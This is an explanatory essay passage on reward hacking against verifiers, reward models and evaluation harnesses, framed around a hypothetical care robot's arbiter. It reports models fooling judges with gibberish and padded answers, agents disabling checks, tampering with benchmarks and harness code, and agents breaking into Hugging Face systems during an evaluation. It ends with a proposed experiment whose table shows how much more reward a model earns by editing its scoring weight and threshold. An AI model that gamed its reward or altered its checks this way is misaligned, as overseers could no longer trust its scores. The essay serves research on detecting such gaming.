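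Tampering can last longer in a self-improving system than in an ordinary one. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines changes to an agent's harness, the code around the language model. Later versions inherit these changes, so damage to the scoring can build up across versions, much as the care robot's threshold rose a little at a time. The paper also cites earlier reports, such as *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), of agents cheating within single tasks by disabling checks, leaking answers or falsifying intermediate results.

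*BenchShield* (2026) reports that agents routinely exploit gaps in coding, command-line, web and desktop benchmarks, for example by reading hidden answers or tampering with the evaluation's state. It proposes mapping each task's resources, permissions and handoff points onto a formal model, so that software can check whether an agent bypassed the intended boundary. Such a model would serve the same purpose as the designers' three conditions for the care robot's arbiter.

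### Combining rules with learned judges

The existing systems most similar to the arbiter are verifiers, programs that developers use when training language models to do mathematics. A verifier checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. A rule-based verifier uses hand-written rules to compare the answer with the right one, so it is simple and fixed, like a smile detector. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the answer and judges it. Its verdict depends on learned understanding, as the concept signal does, but that understanding belongs to a separate model rather than the one being trained.

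Both kinds make mistakes. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that when a rule-based verifier accepts an answer, the answer is correct more than 99% of the time. But the rules reject 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer is in an unexpected form, such as "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes". The rules reject more correct answers as the model being trained improves.

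Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which a learned judge rechecks any answer the rules reject. With a small general-purpose language model as the judge, the hybrid raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers then trained a judge specifically to check answers. It recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49% before this training.

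The better judge worked less well as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while a separate check by the language model GPT-4o showed the answers getting worse. The model in training had learned to get high rewards from the judge by answering with a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish.

Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of judges. Text claiming that the answer was correct fooled their own judge 21.7% of the time before its special training and 35.0% afterwards. The main types of trick fooled two judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning no more than about 1% of the time. When one of these two was used as a source of reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more text to influence.

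A successful training run doesn't prove that a judge is safe. The general-purpose judge in the first hybrid accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time when the researchers tested it directly, yet the model in training never exploited this. The researchers suspect the model wasn't capable enough to do so. An arbiter that worked for a simple robot could fail in the same way once the robot became more capable.

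Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of signal differently in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. Their learned judge was a reward model, which scores each answer on a continuous scale. When they used it alone on problems that are hard to check by rule, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

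Their hybrid, called HERO, uses the rules as a gate. In the version for easy-to-check problems, an answer that fails the rules gets a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and one that passes gets between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model only determines where in that range the answer falls. The researchers compared HERO with weighted averages of the two signals, which are close to the care robot's formula without the threshold. The table gives the test scores after training on easy-to-check problems.

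| Source of reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rules alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Average, with a weight of 0.1 on the rules | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Average, with a weight of 0.5 on the rules | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Average, with a weight of 0.9 on the rules | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Rules as a gate | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Even the best average did little better than the rules alone. Choosing between an average and a gate mattered more than choosing the weight.

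The designs differ most when the rules reject an answer and the judge fully accepts it. The hybrid from Huang and colleagues gives a reward of 1, an equal average gives 0.5, and HERO's gate gives at most 0.05. The care robot's arbiter would give 0, because the gap exceeds its threshold. A high reward is right if the rules have missed a correct answer, but not if the model has fooled the judge. Both cases produce the same two scores, so no formula that uses only those scores can distinguish them. Likewise, the arbiter can't distinguish a contented patient who rarely smiles from a miserable one whom the robot has misled itself into rating as content.

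HERO's narrow ranges don't remove all of the reward model's influence. HERO trains with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same problem. If the rules reject every answer, the reward model's scores alone determine which is best. The usual form of GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so a difference of 0.1 can have as much effect as a difference of 1. The model being trained might still learn to get high scores from the reward model for wrong answers to problems it can't solve. However, Tao and colleagues found that HERO did better on average than the rules or the reward model alone, even after training on hard-to-check problems.

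### Which errors a model learns to exploit

Researchers usually can't measure exactly how inaccurate a verifier is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where they can. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as which tool the request would use. A language model then explains the decision by naming the features that led to it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features matter in each case.

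The researchers trained the model with various flawed verifiers while the exact verifier scored every answer in parallel. One flawed verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its answers. In one example, it named eight features when only three mattered. The flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

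Other flaws had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the model stated the right decision soon gave every answer full marks, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Random errors weakened learning. A language model acting as judge did no harm here, unlike the one that accepted gibberish in the mathematics experiments.

In the original experiments, verifiers that gave too much credit did about 2.3 times as much damage, for a given rate of ranking errors, as verifiers that gave too little. Giving too much credit was still more harmful when the researchers repeated the work with other models and settings, but the size of the damage varied. If the same is true of an arbiter, a threshold slightly too loose may be worse than one slightly too strict. This is a cautious guess based on one kind of task and models of about four billion parameters, which is small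 by current standards.

The padding is gaming, like the care robot's use of the slack in its threshold, so locking the verifier wouldn't have helped. Checking the verifier before training did help. The researchers gave it pairs of answers whose true scores they knew and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. They could predict what kind of failure would follow using this error rate, whether the verifier tended to give too much credit, and how often its reward reached the maximum in a short trial run. A care robot's designers could run the same check on their arbiter, using pairs of patients whose condition a nurse had already assessed.

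### Learned tricks and planned tampering

Most of these results could occur without a model understanding its reward. The models that typed a brace or inflated their grades had repeatedly been rewarded for similar behaviour in training. Turner argues that this can strengthen a habit without making reward the model's goal. The self-rewriting program selected versions of the agent by score, without training its language model, and such selection can favour a lucky change as easily as a planned one.

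Other agents find a weakness while they are working. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents ordinary tasks and tools, and its instructions don't mention evaluation or monitoring. As an agent explores its files, it may find a script or data file that affects its score and use it. It can do this without earlier practice with that trick, but it has to recognize what the file does. That is closer to planning, although the agent didn't start out looking for a way to influence its score.

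In July 2026, agents from OpenAI may have come closer to studying a scorer deliberately. During an evaluation, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

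A care robot would need the same kind of knowledge before it could plan to tamper with its arbiter, since it would have to find out that a threshold exists and what it does. But an agent may want to know how a scorer works without wanting to change it, just as a student may study a marking scheme to find out what the examiner wants rather than to cheat. The finding is also an interpretation of the agents' motives, which are harder to establish than their actions.

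### An experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies tested whether an AI system influences the weight or threshold between two signals. Tao and colleagues compared three weights that they chose themselves. They also varied the cutoff score for counting a reward model's verdict as an acceptance. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 7 reduced the share of wrong answers the model accepted from 46.4% to 18.1%, but also reduced the share of correct answers it accepted from 91.7% to 62.4%. This is the usual trade-off in choosing a threshold, but the cutoff applied to one signal rather than to the gap between two.

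The model in training can affect one weight in HERO, which is larger for problems on which its answers get widely varying scores from the reward model. The model could raise this weight by making its answers more erratic, and the care robot could influence an arbiter that learns from variance in much the same way. But HERO's weight multiplies the whole reward for a problem, so it doesn't change the balance between the rules and the reward model. It is also the same for every answer to that problem, so it doesn't favour one answer over another, much as decoupled approval spreads the effect of tampering evenly. Tao and colleagues didn't test whether the model learned to influence the weight.

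Researchers could test the missing case by extending the experiment on self-grading. Suppose the cue signal is a summary's measured accuracy, 0.2, and the concept signal is the model's own grade for that summary. The arbiter starts with w = 0.5 and t = 0.3. An honest grade of 0.2 earns 0.2, and the most the model can earn depends on what it can change.

| What the model can change | Its best choice | Reward |
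|---|---|---|
| Its grade | Grade of 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Its grade and the weight | Grade of 0.5, w = 0 | 0.5 |
| Its grade and the threshold | Grade of 1, t = 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Its grade and both settings | Grade of 1, w = 0, t = 0.8 | 1 |

The settings could be in a file that the model can edit but is told to leave alone. Without that instruction, changing them might be a permitted way to do the task. The researchers could then see whether the model reweights, loosens the threshold or does both, and whether it does so only when it gains from the change.

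The same experiment could help distinguish a trained habit from a plan. The researchers would give the file and a description of the arbiter to a model that had never been rewarded for changing such settings. If it immediately made the changes in the last row, it would probably be relying on its understanding of the arbiter. With a model that had learned to make those changes in training, they could swap the roles of the two signals, so that w became the share of the model's own grade, and tell the model about the swap. A model acting from habit would keep w at 0 and earn only 0.2, while one that planned would change w to 1 on its next attempt and earn the full reward.
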